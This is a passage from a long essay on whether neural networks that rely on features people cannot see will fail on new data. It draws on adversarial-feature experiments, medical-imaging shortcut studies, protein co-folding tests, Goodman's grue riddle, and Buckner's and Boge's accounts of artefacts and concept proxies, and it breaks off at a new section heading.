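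Gorton and Lewis also suggest that the results with relabelled datasets could arise because attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". A change that makes the original network classify a bird as a cat would then need no pattern found in photographs of cats. It could activate that network's cat detectors through overlap, and might train similar detectors in a new network. We would then learn less from the experiment about hidden patterns in the photographs. But the new network starts with random weights, so it would have to develop cat detectors from a dataset in which visible cats are labelled "deer". Gorton and Lewis offer this explanation as a theoretical possibility, and their experiments do not test it.

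Superposition also complicates Crawford's measure. The copies have the same design and training data, so they may share overlaps as well as features of the photographs. An attack that fools all of them could be exploiting either.

### Which version of step 4 survives

Features people cannot interpret can still generalise to new photographs, as the relabelled datasets show. A network that learned from faint patterns, in images whose visible content was misleading about the labels, still classified 43.7% of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Even if superposition explains part of this, memorised accidents of the training examples would not have helped with photographs the network had never seen. The result refutes the claim that such features cannot generalise at all, but step 4 of the bear static argument is the weaker claim that a network relying on them will fail on new kinds of data.

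That result does not show how much a normal network depends on such features. Adversarial training discourages their use, and the adversarially trained network still classified 90.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, against 95.3% for the standard one. Most of these photographs seem to contain enough robust features to be classified correctly. But a standard network also gives the faint patterns so much weight that an attacker can change its answer by altering them, even when the visible patterns stay the same, which is why its accuracy can fall to zero.

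Step 4 remains true if "new kinds of data" includes deliberately altered images, because non-robust features fail under such changes by definition. An attacker who can alter the training data can also exploit these features. Nakkiran points out that slightly altering every training photograph, while keeping the correct labels, could make the trained network call ordinary cats "bird". From the original study's figures, he calculates that the network would give the attacker's chosen wrong category 43.7% of the time.

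A hospital with a new scanner most needs to know how a model handles data from a different source that nobody has tampered with. Ilyas and colleagues report only a mild test of this, on a later set of photographs that differs somewhat from the original CIFAR-10 test set. Their networks scored 55% after training with random labels and 44% after training with next-category labels. A new scanner could change images much more than that. It might leave the faint patterns intact, or it might smooth them away, as the new resizing program smoothed away the fine variation that the factory detector relied on.

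## Whether features people cannot see hold up on new data

Training a network on images from one hospital and evaluating it on images from another is a harder test of step 4 than using new photographs from the CIFAR-10 source, because hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and routines. If step 4 is right, a network that relies on features people cannot see should do much worse at the second hospital.

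Most of these studies report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Sex and age from photographs of the eye

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of 284,335 patients' retinas. On new patients, the networks told men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Their estimates of age were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. Researchers had not previously thought that this information was present or measurable in such photographs.

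The new patients came from the same two sources as the training patients, a British research project and an American eye-screening service, so the result is strong evidence only of in-distribution generalisation. The screening service used several makes of camera, so the networks probably don't depend on the quirks of one camera. But a test of step 4 would need photographs from a third source.

Poplin and colleagues also mapped the image regions that most influenced smaller networks trained to make the same predictions. Eye doctors examined 100 images for each trait without knowing which trait the network was predicting. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They show where to look for a difference between men and women, but not what the difference is.

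### Self-reported race from X-rays

Unlike the retinal study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) tested its networks on outside data. Each network learned to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays in one of three large American collections and was then tested on the other two. For identifying Black patients, the AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other collections. The results for Asian patients were less stable, with the AUC falling to 0.89 in two of the six outside tests.

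The researchers ruled out several simple explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, and the patients' recorded diagnoses with an AUC of at most 0.61. When the researchers dimmed the brightest parts of the X-rays to remove information about bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still 0.94 to 0.96.

They also trained new networks on X-rays with the coarse structure filtered out. These networks still predicted race well from images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. Fine detail must therefore contain information about race, but this doesn't show that the original networks used it, because the new networks had learned from the filtered images.

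Degrading only the test images lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80 with added noise and to 0.64–0.72 with blur. Banerjee and colleagues emphasise how much ability remained, but the drop is large, and much larger than at other hospitals, where the networks worked almost as well as at their own.

This is the closest real case so far to Boge's imagined network, which uses a reliable feature that people have no concept for. Banerjee and colleagues say that experts cannot identify race from these images, but they list no experiment that measures how well radiologists do. The hospitals were also all American, so they might share a habit of taking X-rays differently for patients of different races. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in two of the collections all patients were X-rayed in the same places by the same procedures.

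### Pneumonia classifiers that recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

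A program could do well on the combined test without examining anybody's lungs, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Let p be the share of all pneumonia cases that came from Mount Sinai (91%) and q the share of all other X-rays that did (20%). A rule that gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH X-ray has an AUC of

½ + (p − q) / 2 = ½ + (0.91 − 0.20) / 2 ≈ 0.86.

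Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set. They also showed that a network can identify the source hospital for over 99.9% of the X-rays from these two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But the token wasn't necessary, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

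The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.815 in Indiana, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone. So the network was probably about as good at finding pneumonia in Indiana as at Mount Sinai and NIH, and testing on both sets together had exaggerated its ability. However, the Indiana figure is uncertain because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

To check that the difference between hospitals was responsible, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals:

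| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more accurately the diagnosis could be guessed from the hospital, the better the network did on the usual test and the worse it did in Indiana. Step 4 predicts this behaviour, and the experiment shows its cause.

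### COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive examples from one collection and all their negative ones from another. The University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021) calls this "worst-case confounding", because a network can succeed just by learning to recognise which collection an X-ray came from.

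DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from Spain, where they lost half their predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better. Neither did networks trained on the Spanish X-rays and tested on the original collections, although all the Spanish X-rays came from one region.

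The researchers then edited images to find out which cues mattered. They swapped the left-right markers between two X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. For the patient without it, the network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

An outside test would not catch every such shortcut. Networks can also detect a patient's sex at new hospitals, so if more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old hospital and the new one, a network could use sex to improve its guesses and still pass. DeGrave and colleagues therefore argue that engineers also need to check which features a network uses.

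Another COVID-19 model shows how hard it can be to tell a discovery from a shortcut. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* describes 38 X-rays that hospital radiologists had reported as normal, although the patients had tested positive. The model flagged 17 of them, while none of the seven radiologists in the study flagged more than two. Since the model wrongly flagged only 3.4% of negative X-rays, we would expect about one of the 38 by accident. It had found something that the radiologists missed, but the 38 X-rays came from its own test set, so it could have been a sign of disease or a trace of how somebody took the picture. The model's overall AUC was lower on outside data but still well above chance:

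| What the network predicts | AUC, same source | AUC, outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, from the retina | 0.97 | Not tested |
| Race (Black patients), from chest X-rays | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Race (Black or White), from chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| COVID-19, with the triage model | 0.93 | 0.80 and 0.84 |
| Pneumonia, trained on two hospitals | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Nobody has identified the feature that held up best, while several of the cues behind the failures, such as metal tokens and text markers, are easy to understand once somebody points them out. This is the opposite of what step 4 predicts. But the hospital also left traces across most of the image that people would struggle to see, and those did not help in Indiana. Whether people can see a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether it will hold up. It matters more whether the feature's link to the diagnosis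 is the same at the new hospital.

More recent reviews suggest that the problem persists. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy people they correctly clear) on outside data, though most still detected over 85% of patients with the condition. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a 2026 review, reports that models trained at a single centre often rely on the type of scanner or the style of annotation.

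### When demographic cues affect a diagnosis

A network that can detect race or age may also use that trait when diagnosing disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in how often a model missed illness. They measured how much a model had encoded about a trait by freezing the model and training a simple classifier to predict the trait from its activations.

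Models that encoded more about a trait tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that judged whether an X-ray was free of disease. This doesn't prove that the models used age, since a network can encode information without using it for its answer.

Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as well. In 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In a separate example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford missed illness about equally often in men and women there, but in Boston its miss rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men.

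Choosing the model that encoded the least about demographic traits led to fairer results on outside data than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. This supports a limited version of step 4. Reliance on a cue that radiologists cannot see may harm some patients at a new hospital even if the model's overall score hardly changes. Yang and colleagues add that demographic information is not always a shortcut, because some traits directly affect the risk of disease, as sex does for breast cancer.

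### Protein models and impossible binding

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Co-folding models predict this shape together with the position of a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to the protein. They are very accurate on standard tests. On one benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands correctly, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. Researchers disagree about whether such models have learned the physics of binding or only which kinds of protein bind which ligands, and where.

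Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of these models with changes that should dislodge the ligand. One of their examples was ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, bound to a protein called CDK2. They replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, then compared the models' predictions with physical simulations:

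| Replacement | Probability of binding in simulation | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four placed ATP in the right pocket |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All four kept it there |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | Two kept it entirely in the pocket, and the others stayed close to it |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | The models kept it at the original site |

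The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because ATP still binds much of the time in the simulation. The other two results are much stronger evidence, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

AlphaFold 3 did respond to some of the changes. Masters and colleagues ran it on 285 protein-ligand pairs and looked at its most confident predictions. It placed 78% of the ligands correctly in the original proteins. After the changes, 42% to 52% of the ligands stayed where they had been.

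The researchers suggest that the models' inputs explain much of this. Most co-folding models look up related proteins in a database. If a few amino acids change, the search probably returns the same relatives, so most of the model's input stays the same. The rule "proteins of this family hold ATP here" is easy for people to understand and should work for most natural proteins, but it fails when an engineer has redesigned the pocket. Whether the models have learned their task therefore depends on whether the task includes redesigned proteins.

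A model can also fail on impossible inputs and still be useful on real ones. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that in tests on known ligands, structures from the earlier AlphaFold 2, which predicts the protein alone, seemed worse than experimental ones for working out how ligands bind. But when researchers used both kinds of structure to search for new ligands, they found about as many with each, and of similar quality.

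### Accuracy on the original test as a predictor

Someone who wants to predict how a model will do on new data could ignore its features altogether and look at its ordinary test score. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the two kinds of accuracy for a wide range of models. For many changes of data, the results fell almost exactly on a straight line:

z(new accuracy) ≈ a × z(original accuracy) + b.

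Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. If a is 0.7 and b is 0, a model with 95% accuracy on the original test should get about 87.5% on the new data, and a model with 90% should get about 81.5%.

R² measures how closely models fit such a line, and is 1 when every model lies exactly on it. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models on a remake of the CIFAR-10 test, and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. The CIFAR-10 models included nearest-neighbour programs, which label a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. These almost certainly use different features from a modern neural network, yet they fell on the same line. For these changes of data, researchers could predict a model's overall accuracy on the new data from its original test score, without knowing which features it used.

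Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why this happens. Each category is a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. In the new data, the clouds are closer together or more spread out, and are shifted in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so the shift hardly matters and all classifiers lose accuracy in the same regular way. The argument fails if somebody who knows the classifier chooses the direction, as an attacker does.

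Accuracy on the original test also failed to predict accuracy on new data for some changes that nobody had designed to cause errors. In a test on tissue samples from a hospital not used in training, models with 95% accuracy on the original test scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals had stained and photographed the tissue differently. For CIFAR-10 pictures with added random noise, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the pictures.

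The models on the line were also trained on data from the same source. In the pneumonia experiment, the researchers changed the training data, and the networks that scored highest at their own hospitals scored lowest in Indiana. A high test score is therefore poor evidence that the data contain no shortcut, but it is good evidence for choosing between models trained on the same data if the line held for earlier models under the same shift in data.

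Knowing a model's features could still improve the prediction if models with more meaningful features did better than the line predicts. Adversarially trained networks are the obvious candidates, because people can recognise more in their metamers. Ilyas and colleagues tested one that scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and a standard network that scored 95.3%. The line used above predicts that they would score about 82% and 88% respectively on new data. If the adversarially trained network scored 85% instead, that would show that adversarial training had helped it generalise better than its test score suggests, but the standard network would still be the better choice.

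Miller and colleagues leave open whether training methods meant to make models robust can raise their accuracy on new data above the line. But Feather and colleagues' comparison of 26 image networks suggests that recognisable metamers do not reliably indicate better performance on unfamiliar images.

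## Real pattern, artefact or stand-in for a concept

Networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, even at hospitals whose data they weren't trained on, and nobody has identified the feature they use. It could be a real physical difference that doctors have no word for, or an artefact of the X-ray equipment or of how the network processes the image. Either would predict the answer, so we can't tell which it is from accuracy alone.

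### Green and grue

In 1739, David Hume argued that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. In 1955, Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty, that the same observations fit many regularities that lead to different predictions. Philosophers call this the new riddle of induction.

Goodman's example is the invented colour "grue". Until some future date, say the start of 2100, a thing is grue if it is green, and after that it is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far was green, so it was also grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green", although the first predicts that emeralds will be blue in 2100.

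Bayes' rule shows why more emeralds would not help:

P(green | data) / P(grue | data) = [P(data | green) / P(data | grue)] × [P(green) / P(grue)].

Both hypotheses give the past observations a probability of 1, so the first fraction on the right is 1. Examining any number of emeralds before 2100 therefore leaves our preference for "green" unchanged.

Goodman called predicates like "green", which we can safely extend to new cases, projectible. We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on the words we start with. Suppose "bleen" means blue before t and green afterwards. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterwards", which also mentions a date. As Buckner tells it, Goodman concluded that we favour "green" only because our practices have long relied on it, which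 may be a historical accident.

Training images have the same limitation as emeralds. If every cow in the images stands on grass, the images support "cow shape" and "grass" equally, and something other than the data must determine which rule the network learns. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the networks favoured colour over shape because colour was easier to learn, but being easier to learn does not make colour more projectible.

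### Quine's answer and its limits

W. V. Quine replied in 1969 that evolution explains our preference for some predicates. Green things look alike to us because noticing such similarities helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. We therefore have some reason to trust the features that strike us as natural.

This is probably the best general defence of step 4, the claim that a model with strange features will fail on new kinds of data. Features that people find natural have been tested over a very long time in many environments, while a feature that a network learned from one collection of photographs has not. The defence works better for some tasks than for others, because our ancestors needed to recognise large animals but never had to predict how a protein folds. Our failure to see a pattern is therefore better evidence against it in a picture of a bear than in a protein.

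Buckner points out that Quine's argument supports natural features but does not show that others fail. Non-robust features are non-natural in Quine's sense, because an attack on them changes a network's answers but not people's. Yet Quine expected mature sciences to gradually give up our inborn sense of similarity and keep whatever features the most successful theories used. Buckner thinks a follower of Quine should welcome the inscrutable features that networks detect if they allowed better prediction and control. The features that support induction may therefore not be the ones people perceive.

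*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) takes a similar view. It identifies Goodman's projectible sentences with the models that scientists call state of the art, and insists that a solution must cover more than grue. On this view, the success of a model could justify the features it uses, whether or not anybody finds them natural. For classifiers, that success would have to include more than the best score on the usual benchmark, since that score may come from a shortcut.

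### Artefacts

Buckner thinks the debate about non-robust features has been limited to two options, random noise and real signal. He adds a third, the artefact, which is a systematic and reproducible pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world. Lens flare is an example. We can work out where the light source was and how strong it was from the bright rings and streaks in a photograph, but most of their appearance comes from the lens and its filters.

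An example from mathematics is the Gibbs overshoot. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the sum is

(4/π) × [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …].

With five waves, the sum peaks at about 1.18, 5% of a cycle after each jump, before it settles near 1. With 125 waves, the peak is still about 1.18 but comes only 0.2% of a cycle after the jump. Adding waves therefore makes the overshoot a more precise marker of the jump's position, but anyone who reads the signal's height from it will still be about 18% too high. In Buckner's example of heart recordings, the overshoot may help to separate the phases of a heartbeat, but using it to measure voltage when calibrating a pacemaker could cause serious mistakes.

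He contrasts such cases with the plumage colours that birds with four types of colour-detecting cell can see and most people cannot. We have reason to call these colours real because they correspond to differences in the feathers. A lens flare changes with the lens, even if the scene stays the same.

The line between a real pattern and an artefact is not always clear. Colour also depends on the viewer, and if "artefact" means an unwanted pattern, whether a pattern counts as one depends on what somebody wants. Buckner gives the example of lens flares, which the director J. J. Abrams used deliberately in a *Star Trek* film. *Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes further. It describes networks' features as products of their design, training data and mathematical operations, and denies that networks read off properties of the world at all. If so, every feature is partly an artefact,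 and the useful distinction is between features that stay reliable when conditions change and those that do not.

An artefact need not fail on new data. A pattern caused by a hospital's scanner will probably disappear when the scanner changes, but one produced by the network's own processing will still appear wherever the network is used, just as the Gibbs overshoot appears at every jump in every signal. To reach step 4, we therefore need to know what produces a feature as well as that it is an artefact.

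### Three tests for one feature

Buckner proposes three ways to tell artefacts from real patterns. We can try them on the faint patterns that let networks recognise cats in the relabelled-dataset experiment, where the visible animal was misleading.

Buckner first asks for a classification of non-robust features and the causes of each type. He starts from Goh's two types: many weak patterns that add up to a strong one, and a good feature mixed with useless noise. Buckner would consider keeping the first type in mature science. The second is as contrived as grue, because the good feature alone would predict at least as well. The cat patterns seem to belong to the first type, since the second would have taught the new network the wrong labels. Their cause is less clear. They may be fragments of visible things, such as whiskers, or they may partly reflect how networks store overlapping features.

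Classifying features by cause has worked for artefacts in network outputs. Early image generators produced pictures covered in faint checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced these patterns to the step size of one operation in the network and could then predict and reduce them.

The second test is whether different methods agree. Sociologists who can't fully trust any single kind of survey have more confidence in an answer that several kinds produce. Li and colleagues in effect ran this test when they compared training with and without labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, non-robust features kept 65% of the value of ordinary images when networks trained with labels, but only 14% when networks learned without labels, by removing noise. Robust features kept 88% with labels and 86% without. Li and colleagues compare the non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless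 pattern that leads a network to a chosen answer.

Their result is evidence of an artefact, but it isn't decisive, because observers can disagree about something real. Birds see colours in plumage that people can't. Agreement can also mislead, since two cameras with similar lenses will produce similar flares. Buckner adds that researchers can't know which aspects of the method to vary until they know what causes each type of feature, so this test depends on progress with the first.

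The third test, in the 2020 preprint of Buckner's paper, is intervention. While living in Germany, Buckner had migraines with visual disturbances only when he cycled through one forest, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The disturbance was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but treating it with medicine would not have changed the trees. By contrast, suppose a network predicts protein folds from complex patterns spread along the whole chain. If biologists could also learn from it how to alter those patterns to produce a chosen fold, that would be strong evidence that the patterns were real.

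This is too strict as a requirement. A rash is a real sign of measles, even though soothing it does not cure the disease. Buckner concedes that some sciences may not need successful intervention. For a classifier, changing the animal and the camera separately would be more informative. This would mean photographing the same cat with several cameras and several animals with the same camera. If the pattern appeared with the cat regardless of the camera, we would have good reason to attribute it to the cat. CIFAR-10 consists of existing photographs, so nobody can run this test on the animals in it, but a hospital could run a similar test by scanning the same volunteers on two machines.

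The journal version of the paper replaces intervention with a broader comparison. Buckner notes that being easy to understand is only one of several virtues an explanation can have, along with others such as precision, accuracy, fit with established theory and insensitivity to background conditions. A feature nobody understands could still be worth using if it did well enough on these other virtues. This is a sensible way to decide whether to use a feature, but it no longer shows whether the feature is an artefact.

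### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge asks what a network has acquired when it uses such features successfully, and whether we should call it a concept. He uses a modest account of concepts, so that the definition alone doesn't rule networks out. On this account, a concept is a fairly stable mental representation that its owner can revise and combine with others, and that helps explain what the owner can do.

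The parrot Alex shows how little it takes to have a concept. To have the concept "red", an animal needs a contrasting concept such as "green", and at least two contrasting concepts of another kind, such as "round" and "square". Colours combine with shapes, so a square can be red or green, but it cannot be round. On this account, the best explanation for how Alex matched unfamiliar objects is that he had a small network of concepts.

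Boge thinks that artificial networks have something less, which he calls a functional concept proxy. Let T be a set of tasks. Something inside a network is a functional concept proxy, relative to T, if

- it does the same causal work as a concept in every task in T, and
- it fails to do that work in some task outside T.

A colleague who votes on your behalf at a meeting is a proxy in this sense, because they don't take over the rest of your job. The definition is broad, and Boge accepts that even an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", although its designers put it there. He thinks neural networks are special because they develop proxies by themselves.

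In an example Boge takes from particle physics, Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, then removed the information about its mass by reweighting the data. If 900 collisions fall in one range of masses and 100 in another, weights of 1/900 and 1/100 make both ranges count equally, so mass no longer helps. In the simpler of two simulations, the network then did no better than guessing. It had evidently relied on information about mass, but Boge thinks it had no concept of mass, because it had no concept of particles or collisions to connect mass with.

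Boge's other main example is a network that generates pictures. When Bau and colleagues switched off the units that were active for trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures. Other units produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. Boge argues that a person who understood bedrooms would not connect beds with smudges, so the network had learned only which pixels go together. This argument is weaker than the one from physics, because the smudges could be a fault in how the network draws. Someone with a leaky pen also leaves smudges on a drawing of a bed, and we don't conclude that the person lacks the concept of a bed.

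Failure outside T is also not enough to distinguish a proxy from a concept. Freiesleben describes a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones, and says the child has learned the concept of addition to some degree. By Boge's definition, the child's ability looks like a proxy. Boge could answer that the child can extend the concept by connecting it with new ones, while a network trained for a single objective has little capacity to do so. That reply depends on how a particular network learns. Boge expected it to become easier to attribute concepts to networks once they took in several kinds of input, as many now do.

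*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes a more generous view, describing networks that generalise as doing "conceptual engineering", a philosophers' term for designing and improving concepts to suit our aims. For example, a network trained to recognise cars developed detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, although it was not trained to detect these parts. Boge could accept all of this and still call the detectors proxies. To settle the matter, we would have to test whether the wheel detector also helps with other tasks, such as counting wheels or recognising a spare wheel on a garage wall.

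### A Hans who really can count

Boge's "Actually Smart Hans Problem" is the reverse of the Clever Hans problem. It arises when a network uses features that

- are hidden from people or hard for them to find,
- occur throughout a large and complex dataset, and
- are very useful for prediction and discovery.

Scientists would then have correct predictions without the concepts needed to understand them. Boge sees signs of this in AlphaFold2, which in 2020 predicted the structures of about two thirds of the proteins in a competition to within experimental accuracy. He quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who said that AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly improving our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

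Looking inside the network may not solve the problem. Boge describes how SciNet, a network with a bottleneck of three units, learned to predict the motion of a pendulum. One unit tracked the damping, another the spring constant (the strength of the pull back to the centre), and the third stayed almost inactive. The researchers could recognise these quantities because they already knew which ones to compare with the units. If a network discovered something as unfamiliar as quantum spin once was, they would have nothing to compare it with.

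Boge thinks proxies make this worse, because a system with real concepts could teach them to us. Buckner treats the same possibility more as an opportunity. Their disagreement matters less to the argument from the bear static than their agreement that a network might succeed by using real patterns that people cannot understand.

### Whether tiny changes rule out alien concepts

Boge rejects the suggestion that a network that uses strange features successfully may have alien concepts, because tiny changes to its input can defeat it. He compares the network to a police officer who lets a fugitive through a checkpoint because the fugitive is wearing a little make-up. We would think that something was wrong with the officer, not that the officer had an alien concept of the fugitive.

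He reasons that anyone who has a concept keeps applying it after changes that don't matter to it. Networks give different answers after changes that appear not to matter. It is simpler to say that the network relies on correlations between pixels, which these changes disrupt, than to suppose that the changes matter to some alien concept.

Boge also cites evidence that the failures are erratic. Networks trained to resist one type of attack often fail on another, such as simulated snow or fog. Heavier snow hides more of the object, but it isn't generally more likely to cause a mistake.

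Buckner's bird example shows a gap in the argument. Suppose someone dyes a bird's feathers with a pigment that is invisible to people but obvious to other birds. If a potential mate then ignored the bird, its behaviour would look to us like a baffling mistake. A change that is tiny to people can be large to another kind of perceiver, and we can't assume that human perception is the right measure when that is the point in dispute. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that the aliens philosophers have imagined were never very alien and that the neural networks we have built are much stranger, which gives us another reason to distrust our sense of what is far-fetched.

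The snow results are harder to explain on Buckner's view. If a network had a stable category with unfamiliar boundaries, we would expect more of the same disturbance to have a larger effect. An erratic response suggests that the network has no such category.

Crawford and colleagues compared separately trained copies of a network, which lets us apply the argument to one attack at a time. If only the attacked network changes its answer, Boge's comparison with the confused officer fits. If the copies also change their answers, as they usually did with larger attacks, the dyed bird is the better comparison, although copies with the same design could share an artefact.

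Boge's argument does not support step 4 even where it succeeds. He uses it to deny that networks have concepts, but he allows that the features behind their answers may hold up on a wide range of data.

### Which concept, if any

Both sides assume that we can tell what a network has learned. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that examples alone cannot settle this. One method he examines, network dissection, finds the part of each picture to which a neuron responds most strongly. It then compares that part with regions that carry labels such as "tree" or "aeroplane". The usual score is

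overlap = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region).

If the neuron responds to 80 pixels, the aeroplane covers 100 and the two areas share 60, the score is the 60 shared pixels divided by the 120 in either area, or 50%. Researchers used this method to conclude that a network trained to recognise places such as hangars and airfields had learned the concept "aeroplane".

Räz objects that the network may detect shiny tubes with horizontal bars rather than aeroplanes. That description could fit the same regions, but the method can't return it unless "shiny tube" is on its list of labels. He compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's warning that the best explanation from a limited set may still be false. Asking people to inspect the pictures doesn't solve the problem, because they will see an aeroplane too.

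This is the grue problem again, with two descriptions of a neuron in place of two descriptions of emeralds. Researchers can test these descriptions now, rather than waiting until 2100, by showing the network a shiny pipe and an aeroplane in matt paint. Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses and making artificial datasets with labels for parts and textures as well as whole objects, though neither guarantees that the right description is among those tested.

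Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, doubts that the parts of a network stand for anything specific in the world. A part may help to produce the right answer without corresponding to anything outside the network. Duede accepts that the inputs and outputs correspond to real things, so the network as a whole is a highly idealised model of its subject. Similarly, physicists have simulated fluids with points on a flat grid that change in separate time steps. The simulation reproduces large-scale flow even though water is not made of a grid.

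This objection applies to the idea that networks contain features too complex for people to understand. Duede says this idea needs at least as much support as the claim that people can understand what networks contain. If nobody could interpret these features even in principle, what reason would we have to believe they exist?

The relabelled-dataset experiment is evidence that the photographs themselves contain something predictive, but it doesn't follow that any particular part of either network stands for it. Freiesleben proposes that a part stands for a concept only if it is active when examples of the concept are present, and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's effect on the network's predictions. The tree units in the picture generator come close to meeting both conditions. Duede could accept this as evidence of what the units do and still deny that we can learn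 anything about trees from them.

### From failure on new data to not knowing the task

Suppose that a bear detector relies on a pattern, invisible to people, that one make of camera produces when it sharpens fur. The detector works in every forest where rangers use that make and fails when they switch to another. Step 4 is true of this detector, so according to step 5 it has not learned its task.

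That conclusion is correct if the designers wanted the model to work with any camera, but wrong if they wanted it only for the camera they had. Somebody has to state which cameras the task covers because, as in Goodman's puzzle, the training photographs fit both tasks equally well. Whether the conclusion is correct doesn't depend on whether people can see the pattern.

Under Buckner's theory, the rangers could do something about the failure. The Doppler effect once misled people about the pitch of passing trains, but forecasters now use it to estimate how fast weather is approaching. Similarly, rangers who knew where the fur pattern came from could correct for the new camera. The detector and the correction together would then do the task, although the detector alone still would not.

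For Räz, the failure shows that "bear" overstated what the detector had learned. Success with ten more cameras would rule out some rival descriptions, but not all. On Duede's view, we should not take step 5 to mean that the network's parts fail to represent bears, because we have no good reason to think that the parts of any network represent such things. We would then have to judge from the network's answers whether it has learned the task.

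Boge's view separates steps 4 and 5 most sharply. A proxy succeeds on one set of tasks and fails on some other, so we should expect it to fail with a new camera. But he could also say that a detector that worked with every camera lacked the concept "bear", if it had no connected concepts of animals, forests or danger. Step 4 would then be false even though the network lacked the concept. Whether it had learned its task would depend on whether the task requires the concept. A biologist who wants to know what distinguishes bears from other animals needs a network that has it, while a ranger who needs an alarm does not.

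## Explanations that make sense to people but mislead about the model

A ranger who wants to know whether a bear detector will work with a new camera might ask how it recognises bears. Suppose a program highlights the ears and snout in each photograph to show what the detector uses. This explanation is reassuring because it makes sense, but it may be wrong. If the detector relies on how fur looks in the old camera's photographs, it will fail with the new camera.

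The belief that understandable models generalise therefore depends on whether the explanations are true as well as on whether people can follow them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

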